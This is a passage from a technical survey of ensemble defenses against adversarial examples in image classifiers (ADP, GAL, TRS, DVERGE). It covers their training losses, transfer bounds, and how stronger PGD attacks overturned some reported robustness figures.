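Pang and colleagues also considered the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a diversity measure. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, so it is high when each member is very sure of a different class. They rejected it because it can outweigh the cross-entropy and reward wrong answers. They also proved that the resulting training problem has no optimum in which every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

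### Why the determinant needs the entropy term

Pang and colleagues prove that when α = 0, the members' optimal predictions put all the probability on the true class for any β, as in ordinary training, so the determinant does not change them.

The reason is the rescaling. If both members in the dog example divided their wrong-class probabilities by 1,000 and moved the difference to "dog", the vectors $u^1$ and $u^2$ would be the same as before, and so would D. Training can therefore make the wrong-class vectors perpendicular while the probabilities behind them shrink toward zero, which also lowers the cross-entropy. (At exactly zero the rescaling would divide by zero, so the optimum is strictly a limit.)

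The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. With α > 0, every member gives the true class the same probability $\bar p_y$ at the optimum, and that probability satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\bar p_y} = \frac{\alpha}{K} \log \frac{\bar p_y\,(C-1)}{1-\bar p_y}.$$

The averaged prediction divides the probability not assigned to the true class equally among the wrong classes. This resembles label smoothing, a common training technique that lowers the true class's target from 1 and gives the remainder to the other classes.

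The entropy term acts only on the average, though, so many sets of member predictions satisfy it equally well. Which of these sets is optimal depends on the determinant. If K divides C−1, the optimum splits the wrong classes into K equal groups, and each member assigns its wrong-class probability only to its own group.

With three members, ten classes and α = 2, the equation gives $\bar p_y \approx 0.588$, which makes both sides about 1.70. Each member splits the remaining 0.412 evenly among three wrong classes, giving each class about 0.137.

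| | True class | Wrong classes 1–3 | Wrong classes 4–6 | Wrong classes 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.588 | 0.137 each | 0 | 0 |
| Member B | 0.588 | 0 | 0.137 each | 0 |
| Member C | 0.588 | 0 | 0 | 0.137 each |
| Average | 0.588 | 0.046 each | 0.046 each | 0.046 each |

The method is called adaptive because the grouping can change from one image to the next, even between two pictures of dogs. Training does not have to fix in advance which member confuses dogs with horses.

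These results describe the best outputs on a training image, assuming networks flexible enough to produce them, but they don't restrict the outputs on nearby images. An ensemble could match the table on every training image and still change its prediction under a perturbation well within the budget, so the theorems do not establish any robustness.

### What disagreement about wrong classes can prevent

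A simple calculation, not taken from the ADP paper, shows how this kind of diversity could help. Suppose an attack lowers all three members' probability for the true class to p, and each member puts the rest on a single wrong class. If they all choose the same class, the averaged prediction is wrong once p falls below 0.5. If they choose three different classes, each wrong class averages only (1−p)/3, so the attacker has to push p below 0.25. Disagreement therefore forces the attacker to lower the members' confidence in the true class further, but the ensemble can still fail when the members disagree on the wrong class.

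The softer predictions leave the ensemble with a smaller margin when the attack fools only one member. Suppose member A in the table becomes certain of one of its own wrong classes while B and C do not change. The average then gives 0.39 to the true class and 0.33 to the wrong one, so the ensemble is barely right. With three ordinary members that are almost certain of the true class, the same failure would leave 0.67 against 0.33. ADP has to make up for the lost margin by making the members harder to fool together, and whether it does so must be tested experimentally.

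### The original evaluation

Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s (small 20-layer image networks) on CIFAR-10 with α = 2. They compared the full method, with β = 0.5, to an ordinary ensemble and to one trained with the entropy term alone. Their white-box attacks targeted the ensemble's averaged prediction. The table gives accuracy in percent. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD started from the original image instead of a random point.

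| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| BIM, ε = 0.01 | 18.5 | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| BIM, ε = 0.02 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 |

At ε = 0.01, full ADP roughly doubled accuracy under PGD without reducing accuracy on clean images. The individual members were slightly worse, with error rates of 9.3% to 9.9% instead of 8.3% to 8.7%, but averaging their predictions more than made up for this. Pang and colleagues also found that attacks transferred less well between members.

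Most of the gain under attack came from the entropy term, which accounts for 19.8 of the 25 points at ε = 0.01. The determinant adds the other 5.2. The entropy term also raised the measured diversity well above that of the ordinary ensemble. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because it lets the members spread their wrong-class probabilities in different ways. They did not report an ensemble trained with the determinant alone, so the experiment can't completely separate the two terms' effects.

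The gains were smaller in other settings. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 rose only from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues think this is probably because the optimal wrong-class probabilities shrink as the number of classes grows, which makes training numerically difficult. They propose softening the members' outputs during training, but leave this to future work.

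The ADP paper also tests ensembles of five on CIFAR-10, where the nine wrong classes cannot be divided evenly among the members. The ADP ensemble kept 44.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 37.4% for the ordinary ensemble. The paper concludes that the method is practically insensitive to whether the classes divide evenly, but ADP's advantage was about 7 points, down from 25 with three members. It shrank because adding two members raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy by 14 points and lowered the ADP ensemble's by 4.

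All of the PGD and BIM figures come from attacks with just ten steps, each of size ε/10.

### What longer attacks found

ADP was one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues got past in 2020. They saw nothing in its loss that should encourage gradient masking, so they expected standard gradient attacks to work. Before running any, they listed several signs that the original attacks had been too weak:

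- ADP appeared to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%, which they considered unlikely.
- BIM tended to do more damage than PGD, although a random start normally helps an attack or makes little difference.
- Ten steps were probably too few for either attack to converge. Two other attacks ran for 1,000 steps, but these also have to tune a setting of their own as they go, so even 1,000 was on the low side.
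- Three of the attacks (BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum) were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

The first sign is weaker than it looks because it compares ADP's accuracy under PGD (30.4%) with the adversarially trained ensemble's accuracy under BIM (27.8%). Under PGD, the adversarially trained ensemble did better than ADP, with 32.8% accuracy. Under BIM, ADP did better, with 31.0% against 27.8%, so there was still some reason for suspicion. The second sign holds for most of the results on color images, but on MNIST, PGD was the stronger attack throughout.

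The step size may explain why BIM often did better than PGD. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε. BIM starts at the original image, so it can push a pixel to the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. PGD starts at a random point, and a pixel that starts at the wrong edge can only get back to its original value. If the gradient pushes every pixel steadily in one direction, BIM's pixels all reach the edge, while PGD's end up on average three quarters of the way from their original values to the edge.

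Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the trained ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released. They kept the budget at 0.01 and strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack on the combined output | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack | 5% |
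| Boundary-following attack, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggests that it had converged by then.

For the last few images, they switched from PGD, which starts near the clean image and moves outward, to the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies. They made this starting image using PGD with a much larger budget of 0.15. The attack then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers, toward the clean image, until the perturbation is small enough. This attack was not yet available when the ADP paper came out, but PGD had already reduced accuracy to 7% before the switch.

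The flaw in the original evaluation was therefore that its attack had not converged. Pang and colleagues had correctly attacked the ensemble's combined output, but changing the step size, the number of steps and the number of repeats lowered accuracy from 48% to 7%.

The final result also shows that ADP is no more robust than the ordinary ensemble at this budget. The ordinary ensemble's 23.4% came from the same weak attack, so its real accuracy is probably lower, but it can't be below ADP's 0%. ADP could still have an advantage at budgets below 0.01, which the reassessment did not test. That would be a modest achievement, since 0.01 is only a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

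### Evidence from a second reassessment

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, used ADP to test automatic checks for attacks that have gone wrong. They reproduced the 48% accuracy with ten steps of PGD on 100 images, and found that 100 steps reduced it to 0%. So did two versions of Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size. The budget is unclear because the paper gives 0.031, but Pang and colleagues had measured only 30.4% at 0.02, so 48% at a larger budget is hard to explain. The result is therefore better evidence that the attack had used too few steps than it is for any particular accuracy of ADP at 0.01.

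One check measures how much of an attack's progress came in its last ten steps, because a converged attack should have leveled off by then. The check flagged every image, but this is little evidence that the attack failed to converge, because the attack ran for only ten steps and so made all of its progress in that window.

An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else. Even without a limit, the original attack failed on 3 of 10 images. It took ten steps of 0.003, so it could not change any pixel by more than 0.03, whatever the limit.

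Pintor and colleagues also tested whether the loss changes erratically near an image, which would make its gradients misleading. For ADP, the loss was very smooth, changing by about 0.01% on average under tiny random perturbations. So the gradients were usable, as Tramèr and colleagues had expected, and the attack only needed to follow them for longer.

### Label smoothing as a possible explanation

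None of this explains why the ten-step attack did so much less damage to ADP than to the ordinary ensemble, which kept only 23.4% accuracy. One possible reason is that ADP's entropy term resembles label smoothing.

Fu, Chen and colleagues found in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that label smoothing alone can make a single network look very robust. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network with heavy smoothing and attacked it at a budget of 8/255. It kept about 75% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the same network without smoothing kept none. Its accuracy was only 67% under a single-step attack, which is suspicious because one step should do less damage than twenty. Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy to 7%, and an attack that made 20 attempts from carefully chosen starting points reduced it to 0.15%.

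Fu and colleagues suggest that larger steps help an attack escape a locally misleading direction. This would fit the drop in ADP's accuracy from 48% to 26% when Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size. The amount of smoothing also fits. Fu and colleagues saw a strong effect once the smoothing factor, the share of the target spread evenly over all the classes, exceeded 0.3, and ADP's optimal true-class probability of 0.588 corresponds to a factor of about 0.46.

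This explanation is still a guess, because Fu and colleagues did not test ADP and their network used a factor of 0.9. It would account for the large gain that the entropy term alone produced in the original evaluation. Running 250-step PGD on the entropy-only ensemble would test it directly, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the full method.

Label smoothing and ADP have also both done poorly against attacks that do not use the target's gradients. Fu and colleagues report that label smoothing does not protect against examples transferred from an ordinary network. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) attacked ADP on CIFAR-10 through a surrogate trained on the ensemble's own answers, and ADP did slightly worse than an undefended network.

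Pang and Jun Zhu, both co-authors of ADP, had by then helped write *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which compares sixteen defenses, including ADP. It plots accuracy against the number of attack steps instead of reporting a single setting, and shows that the ranking of two defenses can change with the number of steps. Dong, Fu and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained defenses were still the most robust.

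## Misaligning and smoothing the members' gradients

ADP shapes the members' outputs on a training image, but it doesn't control how those outputs change when the image is perturbed. Other methods train on this response, measured by the gradient of each member's loss with respect to the image. If the changes that raise one member's loss don't raise another's, an attack on the first should not transfer to the second.

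*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested this on pairs of LeNets, small networks for reading handwritten digits. Eight pairs were trained to respond to the pixels in perpendicular directions, and another eight in parallel. The median transfer rate was about 17% in the perpendicular pairs and 92% in the parallel ones. This comparison exaggerates the method's benefit, because no one would deliberately train members to be parallel. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) also tested ordinary pairs. Under one attack, about 70% of adversarial examples transferred between parallel LeNets, but fewer than 5% between ordinary ones. The paper estimates that the method cuts the transfer rate by about half compared with ordinary training.

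### The gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi extended the idea to larger ensembles. They wanted to reduce the overlap between the sets of directions that fool each member. Existing measures of that overlap were too slow to compute during training or weren't differentiable, so Kariyappa and Qureshi used the alignment of the members' gradients as a stand-in.

Write $g_a = \nabla_x L_a(x, y)$ for the gradient of member a's loss. The alignment of two members is the cosine between their gradients:

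$$\cos(g_a, g_b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

For a whole ensemble they start from the coherence, which is the largest cosine over all pairs of members. Gradient descent makes slow progress on a maximum because it isn't smooth: only the worst pair matters at any moment, and the training signal jumps when a different pair becomes the worst. They replace the maximum with a smooth function of all the pairs, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

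$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big).$$

The full training loss for K members is the average cross-entropy plus a weighted GAL term:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a=1}^{K} L_a(x,y) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{GAL}.$$

A higher λ pushes the gradients further apart at the cost of clean accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi settled on λ = 0.5.

GAL only loosely approximates the maximum cosine. Suppose that, of the ten pairs in a five-member ensemble, nine have a cosine of 0.1 and the tenth has 0.9. Training on the true maximum would put all the weight on the tenth pair. GAL gives that pair about 20% of the weight, and a plain average gives it 10%. Cosines can't exceed 1, so their exponentials never differ by much, and GAL behaves more like an average than a maximum. Multiplying the cosines by a large constant before taking exponentials would bring it closer to the maximum.

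The method also required replacing the networks' usual activation function, ReLU. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope there is also zero, which makes many entries in a member's loss gradient zero. The cosine multiplies the two members' gradients entry by entry. Where one member's entry is zero, the product is zero whatever the other's is, so training gets no signal about how to change the other's entry. Kariyappa and Qureshi switched to leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

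They also trained on copies of the images with random noise added, to misalign the gradients around each image as well as at the image itself.

### What GAL resisted

In the main tests, Kariyappa and Qureshi attacked five-member ensembles with adversarial examples made on a surrogate ensemble of the same size. The surrogates were evidently not trained for diversity, since they left attacks from diverse surrogates to future work. They claimed robustness only against this kind of black-box attack. The table gives accuracy in percent for ensembles of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10.

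| Attack made on the surrogate | Ordinary, ε = 0.03 | GAL, ε = 0.03 | Ordinary, ε = 0.09 | GAL, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step (FGSM) | 28.8 | 58.4 | 13.1 | 32.4 |
| Single step after a random step | 25.7 | 64.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| 10 steps | 8.6 | 67.7 | 3.2 | 44.2 |
| 10 steps with momentum | 10.2 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| 30-step PGD on the logits | 18.7 | 53.2 | 10.2 | 25.4 |

The momentum attack follows a running average of its past gradients, which helps it avoid getting stuck in poor local optima. At ε = 0.03, GAL raised accuracy under this attack from 10.2% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. At ε = 0.09, the gain was only about 5 points. Accuracy under the attack at ε = 0.03 rose less with other designs, from 9.0% to 35.0% with five small convolutional networks and from 10.6% to 42.4% with a mixture of designs.

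The strongest attack depends on the target. The plain 10-step attack did the most damage to the ordinary ensemble at ε = 0.03 and the least to the GAL ensemble. An attacker can try several attacks, so the fairest figure is the lowest in each column, which is 8.6% for the ordinary ensemble and 50.0% for GAL. Even these figures may overstate robustness, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

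Kariyappa and Qureshi also tested ensemble adversarial training, an existing defense that adds single-step adversarial examples from a fixed, separately trained network to the training data. On ResNet-20 it beat GAL on every attack in the table. Its lowest accuracy at ε = 0.03 was 65.9%, and its clean accuracy was 87.9%. Combining the two defenses raised the lowest accuracy to 71.3%. Misaligning gradients therefore helps against transferred attacks, but ensemble adversarial training helped more and reduced clean accuracy less.

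They also found that GAL ensembles had lower coherence than ordinary ones, which confirms that the training has its intended effect. Using the method from Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 study, they counted the perpendicular directions that fool an ensemble and found fewer for GAL. But that method builds its directions from the gradient at the clean image, where GAL is trained to misalign the members' gradients.

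### Gradients that turn within the budget

An iterative attack uses the gradient at the clean image only for its first step. Each later step uses the gradient at the current perturbed image, which can point in quite a different direction.

A small example, which is not from the GAL paper, shows how much can change. Suppose a perturbation has two components, u and v, and changes two members' losses by

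$$\Delta L_1 = u + \tfrac{k}{2}v^2, \qquad \Delta L_2 = v + \tfrac{k}{2}u^2.$$

At the clean image, where u and v are zero, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are perpendicular, so they satisfy a cosine penalty that aims for zero. An attack on the first member moves along u. If k = 0, both members are linear and the attack doesn't affect the second. If k = 10 and the attack moves to u = 0.5, the first member's loss rises by 0.5 and the second's by 1.25, although the attack targeted only the first. With the same k, both gradients are (1, 1) at u = v = 0.1, so they are perfectly aligned there.

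The constant k determines how quickly the gradients turn. If k is small compared with the size of the gradients divided by the size of the budget, the cosine at the clean image is a good estimate of the cosine throughout the neighborhood. If k is large, the attacker may find points where the cosine is very different.

GAL's noisy training images address this only partly. In an image with thousands of pixel values, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any gradient, so the noisy copies rarely resemble the points an attacker reaches by following gradients.

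An experiment in *TRS* (2021), which proposes a training method called Transferability Reduced Smooth ensembles, fits this explanation. The experiment trained three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with only a penalty on the cosines between their gradients. The ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy against a single-step white-box attack at ε = 0.02, but 0% against 50-step PGD at ε = 0.01. An ensemble trained with AdaBoost, a classic method that trains members one after another, kept 28.2% and 2.1%. Compared with AdaBoost, the cosine penalty about doubled accuracy against the single-step attack, which uses only the gradient at the clean image, but did not help against PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step.

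### Bounds on transfer

*TRS* adds a second ingredient, smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x_1, y) - \nabla_x L(x_2, y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2.$$

A linear loss has β = 0, and in the example above β equals k. The theory uses two measures of gradient similarity: $S_{\max}$, the largest cosine between two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels, and $S_{\min}$, the smallest. An adversarial example made for the first model transfers when both models classify the clean image correctly and the adversarial example fools both. In the targeted version, both must predict the wrong class that the attacker chose.

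The upper bound on the probability of transfer is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two models' average losses on clean images, B is the maximum length of either model's loss gradient, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's class on a clean image. The budget ε limits the L2 length of the perturbation. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

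The square root comes from geometry. If two gradients have a cosine of at most S, any perturbation's component along at least one of them is at most $\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ times the perturbation's length. This limits how fast the attacker can raise at least one of the two losses.

Misalignment by itself contributes little in this formula. The bracket equals 2 when the gradients are parallel and 1.71 when they are perpendicular, so perpendicular gradients reduce that term by only 15%, while halving B reduces it by 50%. For example, when $\xi_F + \xi_G = 0.1$, $\ell_{\min} = 3$, $\varepsilon B = 1$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.2$, the bound on transfer is 12.5% with parallel gradients. Making them perpendicular lowers it to about 9%, and halving B while leaving them parallel lowers it to 5.6%.

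The lower bound works in the other direction and gives conditions under which transfer must happen. For an attack that always fools the first model, F, and two models that make no mistakes on clean images, the bound for targeted attacks reduces to

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{a_F - a_G - \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2S_{\min}}}{\varepsilon - a_G}.$$

The quantity $a_F$ is roughly the distance an attack must move along F's gradient on the image where F is easiest to fool. The quantity $a_G$ is the corresponding distance for the second model, G, on the image where G is hardest to fool. Curvature weakens the bound because the proof subtracts an allowance for β from $a_F$ and adds one to $a_G$. Failed attacks and errors on clean images weaken it further.

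*TRS* concludes from these bounds that attacks transfer more readily between models with similar gradients, and that this link is tighter when the models are smooth. Smoothness alone therefore does not always help, because if two smooth models have similar gradients, an attack on one is more certain to work on the other.

The bounds are much less useful as guarantees, for several reasons.

- The lower bound is positive only if G is easier to fool on its hardest image than F is on its easiest. Two identical models can't meet this condition. Every attack transfers between them, yet the theorem guarantees nothing.
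- The targeted upper bound takes $\ell_{\min}$ over every possible input. These include images of the attacker's own class, for which a good classifier's loss is close to zero, so the denominator can't be positive.
- The version for untargeted attacks considers only real images and their wrong classes, which is more sensible. Even so, one image on which a model gives a wrong class 90% probability reduces $\ell_{\min}$ to about 0.11. The theorem then covers only very small budgets.
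- $S_{\max}$, B and β cover the whole input space, whereas training can only influence them near the training images.
- The theorems limit the L2 length of a perturbation, but the experiments limit each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a per-pixel budget of 0.02 allows an L2 length of up to 1.1.

The bounds also concern transfer between two members, so even a perfect result would not show that the ensemble resists a perturbation crafted against all its members jointly. In the linear examples, orthogonal members were vulnerable to such a perturbation.

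### The TRS regularizer

For each pair of members, TRS adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_F, g_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta} \Big(\|\nabla L_F(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla L_G(\hat x)\|_2\Big).$$

The first penalty in *TRS* uses the absolute value of the cosine between the two members' gradients, so it is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. GAL is lowest at a cosine of −1, where the members respond to every small change in opposite ways. *TRS* treats this as contradiction rather than diversity.

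The second penalty is meant to make the members smooth. On each batch, training goes through these steps:

1. It computes every member's loss gradient at the clean images, and from these the absolute cosine for each pair.
2. For each pair, it searches the neighborhood of each image for the point $\hat x$ where the two gradients are longest in total. The search is a form of PGD that maximizes gradient length instead of loss, with six steps of size δ/3.
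3. It penalizes the gradient lengths at $\hat x$.
4. It averages the penalties over all pairs, adds the members' average cross-entropy, and updates the weights.

The radius δ starts small and grows steadily during training, so the members first learn to classify and then have to stay smooth over a wider area.

The penalty limits the length of the gradient (B in the upper bound), not β, which is how fast the gradient changes. *TRS* justifies this by citing earlier work in which limiting gradient length also limits β for common networks. In general, though, a short gradient can still change quickly. For example, a ripple in the loss with height 0.001 and frequency 100 has a slope of at most 0.1 but a curvature of up to 10.

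The second penalty should help for a more direct reason. If a member's gradient is never longer than g in the neighborhood of an image, a perturbation of length d that stays inside that neighborhood can raise the member's loss by at most gd. This protects each member whether or not the others differ from it. In that respect the penalty is more like adversarial training, which also searches for a worst point near each image, than like the other diversity methods.

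The search makes training slow, although *TRS* calls the method lightweight. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 1,292 seconds for TRS, compared with 33 for ADP, 139 for GAL and 350 for DVERGE. At 200 passes, TRS needs about three days on the single graphics card used for the comparison.

### TRS under transferred and white-box attacks

The black-box test is stricter than the one for GAL. It runs 50-step PGD on three ordinary surrogate ensembles, with three, five and eight members, using three random starts and two losses for each. That makes 18 attempts per image, and the target fails on an image if any attempt succeeds. Each target is an ensemble of three ResNet-20s, and the table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

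| Target | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADP | 91.6 | 20.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 74.6 | 58.9 | 39.1 | 5.2 |
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 4.0 |
| TRS | 86.7 | 82.3 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 35.8 |

These results support GAL's original claim. GAL kept 39.1% accuracy at ε = 0.03. Kariyappa and Qureshi reported 50.0%, but with two more members and an easier test. TRS was clearly the best at ε = 0.02 and above, but it also had the lowest clean accuracy, 7.4 points below the ordinary ensemble. That loss is about half the 15 points lost to adversarial training in the DVERGE experiments.

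TRS's accuracy was much lower when the attacker had the weights. Under PGD with 1,000 steps, TRS kept 50.2% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 14.5% at ε = 0.02. DVERGE kept 35.7% and 8.8%, and GAL kept almost nothing at ε = 0.02. TRS's scores were nearly the same with 50 steps, at 50.5% and 15.1%, so stopping the attack too early, the mistake that invalidated ADP's evaluation, is not a problem here in the same way. However, later attacks on TRS were stronger.

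At ε = 0.02, TRS kept 76.1% accuracy when the attacker lacked the weights and 14.5% when the attacker had them, so most of its robustness at that budget depends on keeping the weights secret. The white-box PGD tests on CIFAR-10 stop at 0.02, and accuracy under PGD at the usual budget of 0.03 would be even lower.

In the same paper, an adversarially trained ensemble withstood 50-step PGD at ε = 0.02 on 76.1% of the images it had initially classified correctly, compared with about 17% for TRS. The 76.1% matches TRS's transfer figure by coincidence.

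TRS did better on MNIST, where it kept 92.6% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 66.3% for DVERGE. These scores depend a lot on tuning. Across eight combinations of λ_a, λ_b and the final radius δ, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.15 ranged from 57.4% to 85.1%, and the main result uses the best of the eight. On CIFAR-100, TRS kept 23.0% at ε = 0.01 and 5.3% at ε = 0.02 under 50-step PGD, compared with 11.3% and 2.0% for DVERGE.

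### Separating smoothness from misalignment

TRS has two penalties, so the researchers trained ensembles with each one alone to see which was responsible for its success. They then attacked these ensembles with knowledge of the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training penalty | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, single step, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
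| Smoothness only | 80.7 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Both | 85.1 | 15.1 | 24.9 |

Smoothness accounts for nearly all of the robustness to PGD. Adding misalignment gained 4.4 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. The smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers measured the variation by repeating the attacks with different random seeds, but repeating the training would probably change the scores more.

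*TRS* concludes that both penalties are important but that smoothness contributes more. Its results support a less favorable view of misalignment, which did nothing on its own against PGD. Misalignment contributed most under the single-step attack, where adding it to smoothness raised accuracy by almost 16 points. This is as expected, because that attack relies entirely on the gradient at the clean image. Misalignment still helped against Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which trades off the size of the perturbation against success, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy from 43.0% to 58.1% in one setting.

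Searching for the worst nearby point also improved robustness. When the researchers penalized gradient length only at the training images and kept the misalignment penalty, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 fell from 15.1% to 0.5%. In a separate experiment on MNIST with a budget of 0.15, one search step gave 70.1% accuracy, six gave 85.1% and twenty gave 85.5%.

The ablation leaves open how much a diverse ensemble adds if each member's own smoothness provides most of the protection. *TRS* measured transfer between members and found it low for TRS and DVERGE but not for GAL, even though GAL penalizes cosines directly. That suggests smoothness makes misalignment hold beyond the clean image, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that the combined output withstood attack because transfer was low. Testing one smooth network of the same kind would help to measure the ensemble's contribution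 by showing how robust a member is alone.

*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2024) found that smoothing can reduce an ensemble's diversity. Lowering the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, made a single model more robust but raised the rate at which adversarial examples transferred between members. LOTOS adds a training term, applied layer by layer, to counteract this, and it raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles by 6 percentage points under black-box attacks on CIFAR-10.

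This seems to contradict the upper bound, in which shorter gradients mean less transfer, but the difference may come from how transfer is measured. *TRS* counts the images on which an attack fools both models as a share of all images, whereas a transfer rate is usually a share of the successful attacks. Suppose an attack fools the first model on every image and the second on half of them. After smoothing, it fools the first on only 20% of images and both on 16%. The transfer rate has risen from 50% to 80%, so the members are less diverse, but the ensemble is safer because the attack now fools both models on 16% of all images instead of 50%.

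### Other ways to disperse gradients

*Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2021) combines a gradient penalty with a method that makes the members rely on different high-level features. The penalty is the plain sum of the cosines between the members' gradients over all pairs. The method for diversifying features is a form of dropout, which switches off random units during training. It applies to the last layer before the output, where units respond to complex patterns instead of single pixels. Training sorts these units into intervals by how strongly they are active, and assigns each member one of the intervals that contain the most units. A member keeps the units in its own interval with 90% probability and the rest with at most 10%.

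On CIFAR-100, with three ResNet-18s and 10-step PGD at ε = 0.02, the full method kept 29.9% accuracy, compared with 2.9% for an ordinary ensemble. The ablation resembles the one for TRS. The gradient penalty alone kept 2.5%, no better than ordinary training, and the dropout alone kept 22.4%. The penalty also slowed training the most, because training on a gradient requires second derivatives. Each pass through the data took 703 seconds with the penalty, 93 with the dropout and 54 with ordinary training.

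One of the black-box results suggests that these figures are too high. Huang and colleagues attacked five-member ensembles using two kinds of surrogate: ordinary networks of a different design, and networks trained with the same defense as the target. Attacks from the second kind should be stronger because it is more like the target, and they were against ordinary and ADP ensembles. But for Huang and colleagues' own method, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 was 42.8% with ordinary surrogates and 77.6% with defended ones. The likeliest explanation is that PGD often failed to find good adversarial examples on the defended surrogates, which would be a sign of gradient masking. If so, the white-box scores may be too high for the same reason. Huang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 to 30 steps and still found a clear advantage over ordinary training, but ADP's accuracy kept falling until 250 steps.

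Other variants change what the training adjusts. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (2021) uses an evolutionary search to find network structures that make the members' gradients differ. *DRIFT* (2025) trains a set of filters to have different gradients and different logits. Accuracy stayed high on all four image networks tested when adversarial examples made through one filter, using 40-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, were tried on another. This is a test of transfer between members. GAL also did well on transferred attacks, but those results did not predict how it would perform against an attacker who used every member's gradient at once.

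## Training members to have different vulnerabilities

GAL compares the members' gradients at one point, but the gradients' directions can change within the perturbation budget. DVERGE (Diversifying Vulnerabilities for Enhanced Robust Generation of Ensembles) instead generates adversarial images that fool one member and trains the others to classify them correctly. Yang and colleagues think attacks still transfer between members of ADP and GAL ensembles because diverse outputs and gradients don't correspond well to the members' shared vulnerabilities.

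### Copying another image's features

DVERGE starts with two random training images. Suppose the first, the source image $x_s$, shows a ship, and the second, the reference image $x$, shows a dog. DVERGE perturbs the ship until one hidden layer of a member responds roughly as it does to the dog. With $f_i^l(x)$ for the output of layer l in member i, before the activation function, the resulting distilled image is

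$$x'_i = \arg\min_{z} \big\|f_i^l(z) - f_i^l(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Yang and colleagues took this procedure, feature distillation, from Ilyas and colleagues. They run it as PGD with momentum, taking ten steps of size ε/10 to reduce the distance between the two responses instead of increasing the loss. The limit ε is the distillation budget, a training setting that need not equal the budget of any later attack.

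The distilled image still looks like a ship, but the layers above layer l now receive roughly what they would receive from the dog, so member i tends to classify the image as a dog. A person sees no trace of the dog in the image, so the member must be responding to non-robust features. The image is in effect a targeted adversarial example, except that the attack targets a hidden layer rather than the output.

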